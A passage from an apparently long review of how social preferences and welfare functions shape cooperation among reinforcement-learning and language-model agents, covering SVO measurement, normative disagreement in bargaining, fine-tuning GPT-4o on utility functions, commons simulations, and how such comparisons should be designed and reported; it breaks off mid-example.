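Mixing can also affect what agents learn. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents with SVO target angles, drawing five agents at random for each episode. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed ones, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°.

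The agents played Clean Up and HarvestPatch, which has the same irreplaceable apple patches as Commons Harvest. The table leaves out the two mixed groups with the lowest averages, which did poorly in Clean Up.

| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
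| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists achieved a high return in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of it. They could not all meet their 90° target at once because someone had to take the apples, so most did the prosocial work while these few specialised in collecting.

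McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Clean Up, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. They interpret this as a sign that agents in mixed populations learn more general policies, but they did not test the agents with unfamiliar partners.

The comparison also changes both the variety and the average orientation. There were no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the best mixed populations may have done well because of their average. At 45°, the only average both kinds shared, the mixed populations' 15 per cent higher return in HarvestPatch was well within the variation between them, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Clean Up. A more direct test compares mixed populations with narrower and wider spreads. A wider spread slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch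 when the average was high, but had no significant effect in Clean Up.

In a mixed population, most of the work of cooperating falls on the agents with the highest targets. McKee and colleagues examined one population for each game, and found that these agents cleaned more of the river and were more likely to leave a patch's last apple alone.

More recent work suggests that even agents that care only about themselves can learn to cooperate if they train with varied opponents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), such agents learned to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when their training opponents included many simple players with different strategies. Without these simple players, they ended up defecting.

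In the proposed explanation, an agent that faces varied opponents learns to work out whom it is facing and adapt within an episode. Another learner can then extort it by behaving so that the agent's best response is to accept a worse deal. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that selfish learners can also reach good outcomes if they merely learn at different speeds.

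### When fair-minded agents disagree

Agents can fail to cooperate even if each wants a good result for both. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bargaining game in which two players get something only if they choose the same option.

| Choices | First player | Second player | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
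| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Different options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian sum favours B and maximin favours S. If the first player follows the sum and the second follows maximin, they choose different options and get nothing. The same happens if they swap functions, even though each player then chooses the option that would halve its own payoff. Nash welfare favours a coin toss between B and S that both players can see, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5.

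Two agents that both use weighted sums can also fail to coordinate. The first player prefers B if its sociability weight is below 2, but the second prefers B only if its weight is above 0.5. With weights of 1 and 0.4, respectively, only the first player prefers B.

The asymmetric payoffs cause the problem. If the options paid (3, 2) and (2, 3), a visible coin toss would satisfy every welfare function that treats the players alike. Social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma are easier in this respect because they have one obvious way to cooperate.

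Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. One method was a form of tit-for-tat that learned a cooperative policy for a given welfare function and punished a partner that seemed to defect. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins. In two bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. Another method used no explicit welfare function, but different training runs settled on different options, so those agents also failed when paired.

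In one bargaining game, a version of Coins, the players earned the most in total by always collecting shared coins together, but one player benefited more from these coins than the other. An inequity-averse function, which is the sum of the players' rewards minus a penalty for inequality, let the player who benefited less sometimes take a coin alone. A partner that used the plain sum could mistake this for defection and punish it.

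The proposed remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to follow a different function, the agent picks again from its list, and it punishes only behaviour it still judges to be defection. In the two-option game, players that accept both functions and pick again at random after each mismatch lose one round on average.

The table shows how well this worked in the bargaining version of Coins. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two functions.

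| First player accepts | Second accepts only the sum | Second accepts only inequity aversion | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only inequity aversion | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one combination of functions performed badly, and performance mostly recovered when either player was flexible. In that combination, each player presumably had the function that favoured itself. If they had swapped functions, neither would have claimed more than its partner was willing to allow.

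The agents in these tests knew each other's rewards, and the researchers wrote the list of functions by hand. Even under these conditions, a flexible agent is open to exploitation, because it ends up following the function of any partner that refuses to change. In the two-option game, the players' average payoffs per round, once they have settled, are:

| | Second accepts both functions | Second insists on S |
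|---|---|---|
| First accepts both functions | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| First insists on B | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each player does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible otherwise, so choosing how many functions to accept is another bargaining problem.

Stastny and colleagues show that no policy can fully avoid this trade-off. Suppose one pair of policies reaches B, another reaches S, and both pairs are equilibria. If the first player uses its B policy against a partner using the S policy, it can't get more than 2, because its S policy is a best reply and earns 2. By the same reasoning, the second player can't get more than 1. Either agreement would be better than this for one player and no worse for the other. But to be sure of reaching one, at least one player needs a policy that its partner could exploit.

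## Do language models act on a stated social preference?

In most experiments so far, researchers specified the agents' decision function as a formula or a training reward. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, usually has no such formula. Its designer can describe a preference in the prompt (the text the model receives) or train the model further on examples of it. An experimenter must then infer from the model's choices which function it follows, if any. In tests so far, a preference stated in the prompt has often shifted a model's choices, but a preference measured in one game has predicted behaviour in another poorly.

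### Inferring a function from choices

One common tool is the SVO slider, a questionnaire that psychologists developed for people. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) was already applying it to language models three years ago. Each of its six items offers nine ways to divide points between oneself and someone else. The score is an angle:

SVO = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

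An angle above 57.15° counts as altruistic, one between 22.45° and 57.15° as prosocial, and one between −12.04° and 22.45° as individualistic. Anything lower is competitive. The six items imply the following angles for three decision functions:

| Decision function | Angle |
|---|---|
| Own payoff only | −7.8° to 7.8° |
| Utilitarian sum | 37.1° to 52.9° |
| Maximin | 37.5° |

The ranges arise because some items have options that are tied or nearly tied. On one item, every option pays the chooser 85 points, so a selfish agent has no reason to prefer any of them. On another, the chooser's and the other person's points add up to 150 or 151 for every option, so an agent that maximizes the total has almost no reason to prefer any of them.

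An angle of about 37° therefore fits both the sum and maximin. We can distinguish them by looking at the answers to individual items, because on the fourth item the sum favours keeping 50 and giving 100, while maximin favours keeping 63 and giving 68.

Allocation games can also reveal the form of a function. In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has no say. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which each dollar given up brings the other player only 25 cents. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of dollars gives everything away if its sociability weight is above 4 and nothing if it is below. In the ordinary version, the threshold is 1. A model that gives away half in both versions can't be maximising such a sum.

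A third method fits weights to many choices at once. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It played three two-player games with six sets of payoffs each, in 50 sessions, and also stated what it expected the other player to do:

- In a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing.
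- In a trust game, the first player can invest money, which grows, and the second can return some or keep it all.
- In an ultimatum game, the first player proposes a split, and both get very little if the second rejects it.

The fitted function contains the envy weight α and the guilt weight β from inequity aversion. A third weight, κ, applies to the payoff the agent would get if the other player used the same strategy. Lu and colleagues assumed that agents are more likely to choose strategies with higher utility, then found the weights that best explained the choices.

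| | Envy α | Guilt β | Same-strategy weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a second player whose partner has cooperated can also cooperate, which gives each player 45 points, or defect, which gives the second player 90 and the partner 10. Leaving κ aside, cooperating is worth 45 to the second player and defecting is worth 90 − 80β, so cooperating is better if β exceeds 0.56. GPT-4o cooperated 90 per cent of the time in this position and people 15 per cent, which is consistent with their fitted weights.

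### How wording changes the answer

GPT-4o's guilt-like pattern depended on the prompt. The figures above come from instructions that Lu and colleagues adapted for machines. They also tried the instructions that human participants received.

| Instructions | Cooperates first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Original | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

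The last column implies a different decision function, although Lu and colleagues call the results qualitatively similar. Cooperating with a defector in the game above loses the cooperator 5 points, gives the defector 75 more and leaves the cooperator 80 behind. An agent motivated by envy and guilt has no reason to do that, whereas an agent maximising a weighted sum would do it at any sociability weight above 1/15. The same model looks inequity-averse with one set of instructions and unconditionally generous with the other. Raising the value of a point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars changed little.

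Questionnaires have the same weakness. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) reports slider test results for eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4), two Qwen3.5 models, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5.4's average was self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose. Reversing the order of the options lowered the average angle of some models and raised that of GPT-5.4.

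Fitted weights can also misrepresent a model's preferences if it mispredicts what others will do or misunderstands the rules. GPT-4o cooperated first 97 per cent of the time, but predicted that only 53 per cent of others would. Three of the eight models in Saponara and colleagues' study passed a comprehension test on the game less than 23 per cent of the time.

A model's training data may also describe the game, in which case the model can repeat a textbook answer or a well-known experimental finding without weighing anyone's payoff. Neutral labels such as X and Y make a game harder to recognise, but the model may still recognise it from the pattern of payoffs.

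### From one game to another

Saponara and colleagues directly tested whether a measured preference predicts behaviour in a second task, a centipede game. Two players take turns either taking three-quarters of a growing pot or passing. Taking ends the game and leaves a quarter for the other player. If nobody takes by the sixth turn, both get nothing in one version and equal shares in the other.

The models' default play differed widely. GPT-5.1 always passed in the equal-shares version, while GPT-5.4 took the pot from the third turn on. On average, a model's slider score had no detectable link to how it played. Eight models are too few to rule out a modest link, and the scores shifted with wording, so the result mainly shows that a single slider score does not reliably predict play.

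Stating a preference worked better. Saponara and colleagues gave each model a human participant's six slider answers, the resulting angle and its label, and told the model to act accordingly. They did this with 56 sets of answers. Models given more prosocial profiles generally took the pot less often, except on the last turn of the version that ends with nothing, where passing would hurt both players.

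Passing also requires more concern for the other player at later turns. If a player expects the other to take the pot next, it loses 10 by passing at the first turn and gives the other 50, which requires a sociability weight of 0.2. By the fifth turn, it loses 90 and gives 130, which requires 0.69. The models mostly took the pot more often as the game went on, as expected under a weighted sum. But a selfish player also passes if it expects the other to pass, so a pass alone doesn't show concern.

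The profiles brought the models' choices closer to people's, cutting the average error by 25 per cent in one version and 36 per cent in the other. But in the version that ends with nothing, a player choosing at random came closer to human behaviour than six of the eight models. The prompt contained both the label and the answers, so a model could have responded to a word such as "prosocial" without using the numbers. Leaving out the label would test this.

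*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) reports a similar effect in Port of Mars, a game about sharing resources. Players with low assigned SVO angles rejected more trades and more often asked for more than they offered.

### Training a model on a utility function

Prompts worked less well for GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues found that it cooperated at high rates even when the prompt described it as purely self-interested, so they trained two versions of the model, each on 400 worked examples of the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma.

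The self-interested version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version learned to maximise

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other used the same strategy

with κ = 0.5. The second part expresses Kant's idea of acting as one would want everyone to act. It contains no term for the other player's payoff. But each player is equally likely to move first or second, so an agent's expected payoff when both use the same strategy is half the pair's total. The moral function therefore favours rules that would give a high group return in a uniform population.

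Every example had different payoffs and showed the calculation step by step. The calculations assumed that others cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment: 33 per cent when moving first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection. In one example, each player got 81 if both cooperated and 38 if both defected, while a lone defector got 90 and its partner got 34.

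| Strategy | Expected payoff | Payoff if both use it | Moral score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, but always defect when second | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate first, and copy the other when second | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Always defect | 49.4 | 38 | 43.7 |

The self-interested agent should choose the first strategy and the moral agent the second. For 80 per cent of the training examples, Lu and colleagues selected payoffs for which an altruistic or inequity-averse agent would choose something else.

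After training, the self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first and never when it moved second. The moral version cooperated 98 per cent of the time when it moved first and 89 per cent of the time when it moved second and its partner had cooperated, much like the original GPT-4o. The moral version and GPT-4o differed most in the game where mutual cooperation pays each player only 45. If one player defects and the other cooperates, they get 100 between them, more than the 90 from mutual cooperation, so defecting is the better reply to cooperation under the moral function. GPT-4o still returned cooperation 90 per cent of the time, while the moral version did so 32 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the moral version had learned something more specific than being nice.

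The self-interested version seems to have learned a habit of cooperating first as well as the goal of maximizing its own payoff. In the same game, it cooperated first even though defecting first had a higher expected payoff under both the beliefs in the training examples and those the model itself stated. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first was best.

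Training on one game also carried over poorly to the others. In the ultimatum game, a responder that rejects the most unequal offer gets 10 points instead of 15. A self-interested agent should accept it, and Lu and colleagues say a Kantian agent should too. The self-interested version never accepted this offer, and the moral version accepted it 2 per cent of the time. In the trust game, the self-interested version returned money 55 per cent of the time, although it would have earned more by keeping it.

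The trained versions also test the fitting method, because we know which weights they were trained to have. The self-interested version should have had a guilt weight of 0 and a κ of 0, but the estimates were 0.22 and 0.17. The moral version should have had weights of 0 and 0.5, but the estimates were 0.44 and 0.41. Either the training was incomplete or the method can't fully separate guilt from Kantian concern. It is therefore safer to treat a fitted weight as a summary of a model's choices than as a measure of what the model values.

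### Prices and self-driving cars

Lu and colleagues then tested the models in settings unlike the training games. In a pricing simulation, two copies of a model sold competing products for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was 1.93. There were two prompts, one stressing long-run profit and the other that undercutting a rival raises sales.

| Model | Price with long-run prompt | Price with undercutting prompt |
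|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The prompt changed each model's price by 0.20 to 0.31, while the choice of model changed it by at most 0.20. With only three runs per condition, the smaller differences are uncertain. The moral version's price of 1.44 is below even the competitive price, and its utility function doesn't explain this. The function counts only the two sellers, who both earn most if both charge 1.93. With κ = 0.5, two moral sellers in a single round would settle on about 1.71. Lu and colleagues see the moral version's low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, which would make sense if the function also counted customers.

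In another test, the models considered buying a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. The self-interested version's willingness to buy averaged 20 out of 100 when it imagined riding with a relative and 87.5 with a co-worker. The moral version stayed at about 66 either way. Lu and colleagues attribute the self-interested version's difference to self-interest under changing stakes, but the agent imagines itself in the car both times, and the function it learned gives no special weight to relatives. A purely self-interested buyer would also want a car that protects its passengers, and this version rated its willingness to buy that car near zero.

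### An orientation that drifts

In *Beyond Self-Interest*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent's social preference vary as agents interact. Their agents, called ASVO, run on Concordia, a platform for text-based social simulations. Each agent starts with one of four orientations (altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive), described in a paragraph of its prompt. It also rates each of its eight desires, such as comfort, recognition and a sense of superiority, from 0 to 10.

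At each step, the language model:

1. updates the agent's desires in light of what just happened;
2. estimates the desires of the other agents;
3. calculates how satisfied the agent and the others are, compared with expected levels;
4. computes an angle, the arctangent of the others' satisfaction divided by the agent's own;
5. proposes several actions and picks the one that best satisfies the agent's own desires while keeping the angle within the range for its orientation.

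If the angle leaves that range, the program changes the prompt to steer the agent back. The orientation therefore limits self-interest instead of serving as a weight in a sum.

This angle measures something different from the questionnaire's. If an agent's satisfaction is 4 and the others' is 6, the angle is 56°. If bad luck then lowers the others' satisfaction to 4, the angle drops to 45°, although the agent cares about them as much as before. Lin and colleagues also add a constant that keeps both satisfaction scores positive, so the angle always lies between 0° and 90° and can't fall in the questionnaire's competitive range, which is below −12.04°.

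The agents spent six steps in school, workplace and family scenes, using GPT-5, Qwen3-235b, DeepSeek-v3 or Gemini-2.5 as the language model. Their angles stayed within the intended ranges, but the steering would tend to produce that result. Altruistic and prosocial agents generally cooperated more than the other two types. Cooperation also varied with the setting. In the school scenes, the share of cooperative actions among altruists rose from 0.15 in a two-person dormitory to 0.56 in a class election. The share among prosocial agents rose from 0.22 to 0.28, so they cooperated more than the altruists in the dormitory.

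Other language models rated each action from 1 to 5 for naturalness and human-likeness. In the school scenes, ASVO averaged 4.80 and 4.82, while the best earlier method averaged 4.36 and 3.94. According to the *Appendix of Beyond Self-Interest* (2026), the judge knew each agent's orientation and considered what would be natural for that orientation. This favours ASVO, because the earlier methods had no explicit model of SVO. The ratings measure how well another model thinks the agents play a role, not whether people would agree or whether the group was better off.

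### Sharing a fishery

GovSim, a commons simulation from 2024, measures results for the group. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes five copies of a model sharing a resource for 12 months, alternating between harvesting and discussion. If they take too much, the resource collapses. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's measures as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and overuse.

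*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going in the original tests, and it attributes most failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. A collapse is therefore weak evidence of selfishness. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 fish and the remaining stock doubles each month. When the lake is full, five agents that care equally about everyone can safely take 50 fish between them. If they wrongly think the stock triples, they might take 67, and the lake would recover to only 66.

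Rules that the agents make themselves can help, but only if there is enough to share. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents propose rules for a fishery and vote on them. When fish were abundant, this raised the survival rate of the whole community by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the harvest could not support all five agents, a shortage that no sociability weight can fix. Longer reasoning and a treasury stocked in advance each helped somewhat.

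That benefit from longer reasoning contrasts with Lu and colleagues' results for o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025 that reason before they answer. Both cooperated in at most 2 per cent of cases in the Prisoner's Dilemma and trust games, and both always accepted unequal offers in the ultimatum game. They followed self-interest more closely than the version of GPT-4o trained to do so, even though they had no such training. They also expected little cooperation from others, but that doesn't explain their choices, because they almost never reciprocated even when their partner had already cooperated or invested. Better reasoning can lead a self-interested agent to defect in a two-player dilemma, but it can also help the same agent see that overfishing will ruin its own future catch in a fishery. We therefore can't conclude from two-player games whether reasoning models would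 contribute less to a public fund.

### Dividing work among others

When a model divides benefits among others and gets no share itself, its choices show how it combines their welfare, not how much weight it gives itself. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models assign questions to 12 smaller language models of differing ability, treating each assignment as a job that benefits the recipient. They measured efficiency as the number of correct answers divided by their cost, and fairness as the equality score for the number of assignments each recipient got. The overall score was efficiency multiplied by fairness.

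| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Both simple rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. No model's efficiency exceeded 70, although maximizing output alone could raise it to about 122. This casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' conclusion that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. GPT-5-High distributed work much less equally than random choice did and was only slightly more efficient.

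Mistaken beliefs are a better explanation for some of the models. Each recipient had an initial rating, and Shi and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5 relied on these ratings more than on actual results. The allocators also saw only the three most recent turns, so they may have lost track of who had received little work. Even a fairness-minded allocator could produce unequal results under that limit.

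Prompts again changed the outcome. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. In a test of ten models, promising rewards for equality or threatening penalties for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average but lowered efficiency somewhat. Presenting fairness as a value in itself raised fairness by only 0.02. The models were from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

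## How should a comparison be run and read?

An experiment that changes only the decision function shows which function did better in one environment, with one level of resources and one mix of agents. Earlier results often changed with the setting. In Phoenix, for example, the gaps between functions narrowed when bulldozers were plentiful, and selfless agents lost more land as selfish ones joined them. To support a wider conclusion, a researcher has to run every function in every combination of settings.

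| What varies besides the function | What the experiment can then show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Which function did better in that one setting |
| Environment | Whether the same function leads in different tasks |
| Resource level | Whether its lead depends on scarcity |
| Population | Whether it suits a group that adopts it together, an agent that uses it among others, or both |

Testing every combination of four functions, five environments, three resource levels and two populations takes 1,200 training runs, with ten runs for each of the 120 combinations. Varying one factor at a time takes fewer runs but can miss how the factors interact. If a researcher makes bulldozers scarce only in uniform groups, and adds selfish agents only when bulldozers are plentiful, the researcher can't tell whether scarcity makes exploitation worse. Testing every combination with two resource levels instead of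 three takes a third fewer runs and still answers that question.

The weight on others and the form of the function need to vary separately too, unlike in Wei and colleagues' main comparison.

### Equal tuning

Learning agents have settings, such as how far each update may change their behaviour, and a poor choice can make a good decision function score badly. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, lowering one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which moved them ahead of a rival that had been beating them. A comparison that tuned only the rival would have wrongly ranked it above them.

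In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) ask researchers to tune every method with the same computing budget. For decision functions, that budget also has to cover tuning the function's own parameters. A plain sum has none, while inequity aversion has separate strengths for envy and guilt. A researcher who tries 20 versions of inequity aversion and one sum gives inequity aversion 20 chances to do well by luck.

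If 21 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the one that scores highest will on average look almost two standard errors better than it is. Choosing a setting with one set of training runs and reporting its results from new runs removes this bias.

Tuning also requires choosing a score to optimize. If a researcher tunes every function for group return, an agent trained on maximin may end up with settings that make it bad at maximin. The experiment is then a reasonable test of which function produces the highest group return, but it doesn't show how well agents can learn each function.

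### How many runs?

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random events, such as an agent's starting behaviour and its early exploration. Two training runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different results. For example, only one of the two groups of agents might find a good division of labour.

Testing a trained group many times doesn't remove this uncertainty. *TANDEM* (2026) trained one policy per method and tested each on 100 simulated worlds not used in training. *TANDEM* acknowledges that a statistical test on those worlds compares only these particular policies and can't show whether retraining each method would produce the same ranking. Similarly, seven agents that learned together in one run provide only one observation of their decision function, because each agent's behaviour shaped the others'.

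With very few runs, even large differences between methods are weak evidence. *CRAX* trained each of its methods 20 times in eight environments and measured how the margin of error shrank with more runs. The margin was about 90 per cent of the average score with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. In two environments the margin looked smaller with three runs than with 20, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. In the hardest environments it was still about 30 per cent after 20 runs, because some agents never learned the task.

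A comparison should include a margin of error, because one of two equally good methods will come out ahead by chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which comparing averages of five runs made a useless change look like an improvement more than half the time. Gorsane and colleagues found that a third of 75 papers on cooperative learning agents gave no measure of uncertainty.

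Their protocol recommends ten training runs per method. To combine results across tasks, it uses the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of results before averaging. It calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the existing runs to see how much the average varies.

These are sensible defaults, but Gorsane and colleagues wrote them for agents that share one reward, and social dilemmas need two changes. First, the report should also give the number of runs in which the group collapsed, because the interquartile mean can leave them out. If eight runs return 100 and two return 0, the mean is 80 but the interquartile mean is 100. Second, a researcher should report the score of the final policy as well as that of the best policy found at any point in training, which is the one the protocol uses. In Wei and colleagues'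 two-agent Harvest, the more selfish agents got worse late in training, and the best policy's score alone would not have shown it.

The number of runs also limits how many questions an experiment can answer. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) compared three ways of governing a simulated group, with five runs each. Comparing each pair on five measures takes 15 tests. On several measures, every run of one system beat every run of another. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. Multiplying by 15 to allow for the number of tests gives 0.12, so no difference, however large, could have met the usual cut-off of 0.05. With six runs each, the same pattern would have given 0.03 after the same correction.

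### Does the winner change with the environment?

Before naming a best function, a researcher should test whether one function's lead over another depends on the environment (an interaction). Guo and colleagues' results for reward exchange show why. The table gives the returns from two of their settings as fractions of the best return in each environment.

| Sharing | Clean Up | Harvest Open | Average |
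|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Common reward | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The ratio of 0.5 leads by 0.46 in Clean Up and trails by 0.33 in Harvest Open. Averaging the two puts it slightly ahead, which describes neither environment. The interaction is the difference between 0.46 and -0.33, about 0.8. If an interval around that difference excludes zero, the conclusion should name a winner for each environment.

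Estimating an interaction between function and environment takes twice as many runs per combination as comparing two functions once with the same margin of error, because the estimate combines the noise in four averages instead of two. A small experiment can therefore easily miss an interaction. An interval from −0.1 to 0.9 doesn't justify saying that the environment makes no difference to the comparison, even though it includes zero.

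Some interactions appear only because of the units used. If a function leads by 10 apples in one orchard and by 100 in an orchard ten times as rich, its lead has grown in apples but not as a percentage. Changing units can't remove a change of winner, such as the one in the table.

### No score is neutral

Any measure that ranks groups by their members' payoffs is itself a welfare function, and it favours agents that pursue it. The earlier example illustrates this. Allocation A gives three agents 10, 10 and 1, B gives them 6 each, and C gives them 9, 7 and 4. Suppose agents using the sum reach A, agents using maximin reach B, and agents using Nash welfare reach C. The table below shows each score as a fraction of the best in its column, with Nash welfare calculated as a geometric mean.

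| Agents' function | Scored by the sum | Scored by the smallest payoff | Scored by Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Maximin | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Nash welfare | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Each function ranks first when judged by its own score. The balanced agents in Phoenix had the same advantage, because they pursued the sum that Hogg and Jennings measured. Choosing the function whose worst score is highest does not avoid this problem, because that rule is itself maximin applied to the scores. It selects maximin, whose worst score is 0.86.

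The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of systems. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, the unconstrained system produced the most cooperation and the governed system the least in all five runs. The order was reversed for autonomy, integrity, fairness and a combined ethical score, also in all five runs.

### Which function do people endorse?

Researchers might settle the choice by asking people which outcomes they prefer, but the evidence conflicts. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked American adults to pick the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one example, the proposals cut the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

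| Proposal | Savings for each group, in dollars | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

When the sum and the product led to different options, people chose the product's option more often. Without charts, they chose it in 116 of 216 answers and the sum's option in 37, whereas random choice would have given 72 for each. With charts, they chose the product's option in between 145 and 165 answers and the sum's in between 24 and 38. They chose the product's option more often even when the only chart used area to represent the sum.

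In the example, proposal three is also the most equal and the best for the worst-off group, so people could choose it for either of those reasons rather than for its product. Moore and colleagues therefore ran further comparisons, in which people also preferred the option with the highest product to the one favored by maximin and to the one with the highest sum after a penalty for inequality.

Two details make the result less clear-cut. When the same option had the largest sum and the largest product, people without charts chose it only 42 per cent of the time. When the two differed, they chose the option with the largest product 54 per cent of the time, so something besides the size of the product must have influenced them. Which option has the largest product also depends on the starting point. If every group began with benefits worth 100 dollars and the calculation included them, proposal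 two would have the largest product.

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) reached a different answer in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*. Their participants, also recruited in the United States, played a hotel manager who serves one drink to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables of four drinks, with numbers showing how much each guest would enjoy each drink. The table below reconstructs one of these tables and adds the product of the two guests' numbers.

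| Drink | Guests' enjoyment | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Second | 5 and 8 | 13 | 5 | 40 |
| Third | 4 and 11 | 15 | 4 | 44 |
| Fourth | 2 and 12 | 14 | 2 | 24 |

Maximin explained the choices best, whether the manager was a person or a robot and whether the guests were friends or strangers. When participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, the sum explained their choices about as well as maximin.

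The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Gates and colleagues tested the sum, maximin, the largest single utility and equality, but not the product. Refitting their data with the product included would be a direct test, because in this table the product favours the third drink and maximin favours the second. The questions also differed. "Best compromise" may suggest agreement, while a manager with two guests may think first of not disappointing either. Moore and colleagues also cite work by Bruner in which participants preferred the largest total to the best outcome for the worst-off.

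Even consistent survey results would show only what people endorse in short scenarios, not what a group of agents ought to pursue. It is therefore safer to name one main measure before the experiment and report several others too. Group return, the smallest payoff and the equality score suit most environments, and Nash welfare can be added where a payoff of zero has a clear meaning. Environment-specific measures, like those in SocialJax, help explain how a group got its result. Publishing every agent's payoff in every run takes little effort and lets readers apply whichever function they accept.

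A researcher also needs environments where the functions disagree, and these can be rare. The sum and the product disagreed in 0.8 per cent of the scenarios that Moore and colleagues generated from three payoff levels. When payoffs could range from 1 to 101, they disagreed in 17 per cent, and in three existing collections of moral judgements they disagreed in 0.7 to 15 per cent. Selecting the cases of disagreement is a good way to tell functions apart, but a researcher then can't tell from the results how often the choice of function matters.

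### Combining environments

Suppose function F scores 100, 4 and 4 in three environments, and function G scores 90, 6 and 6.

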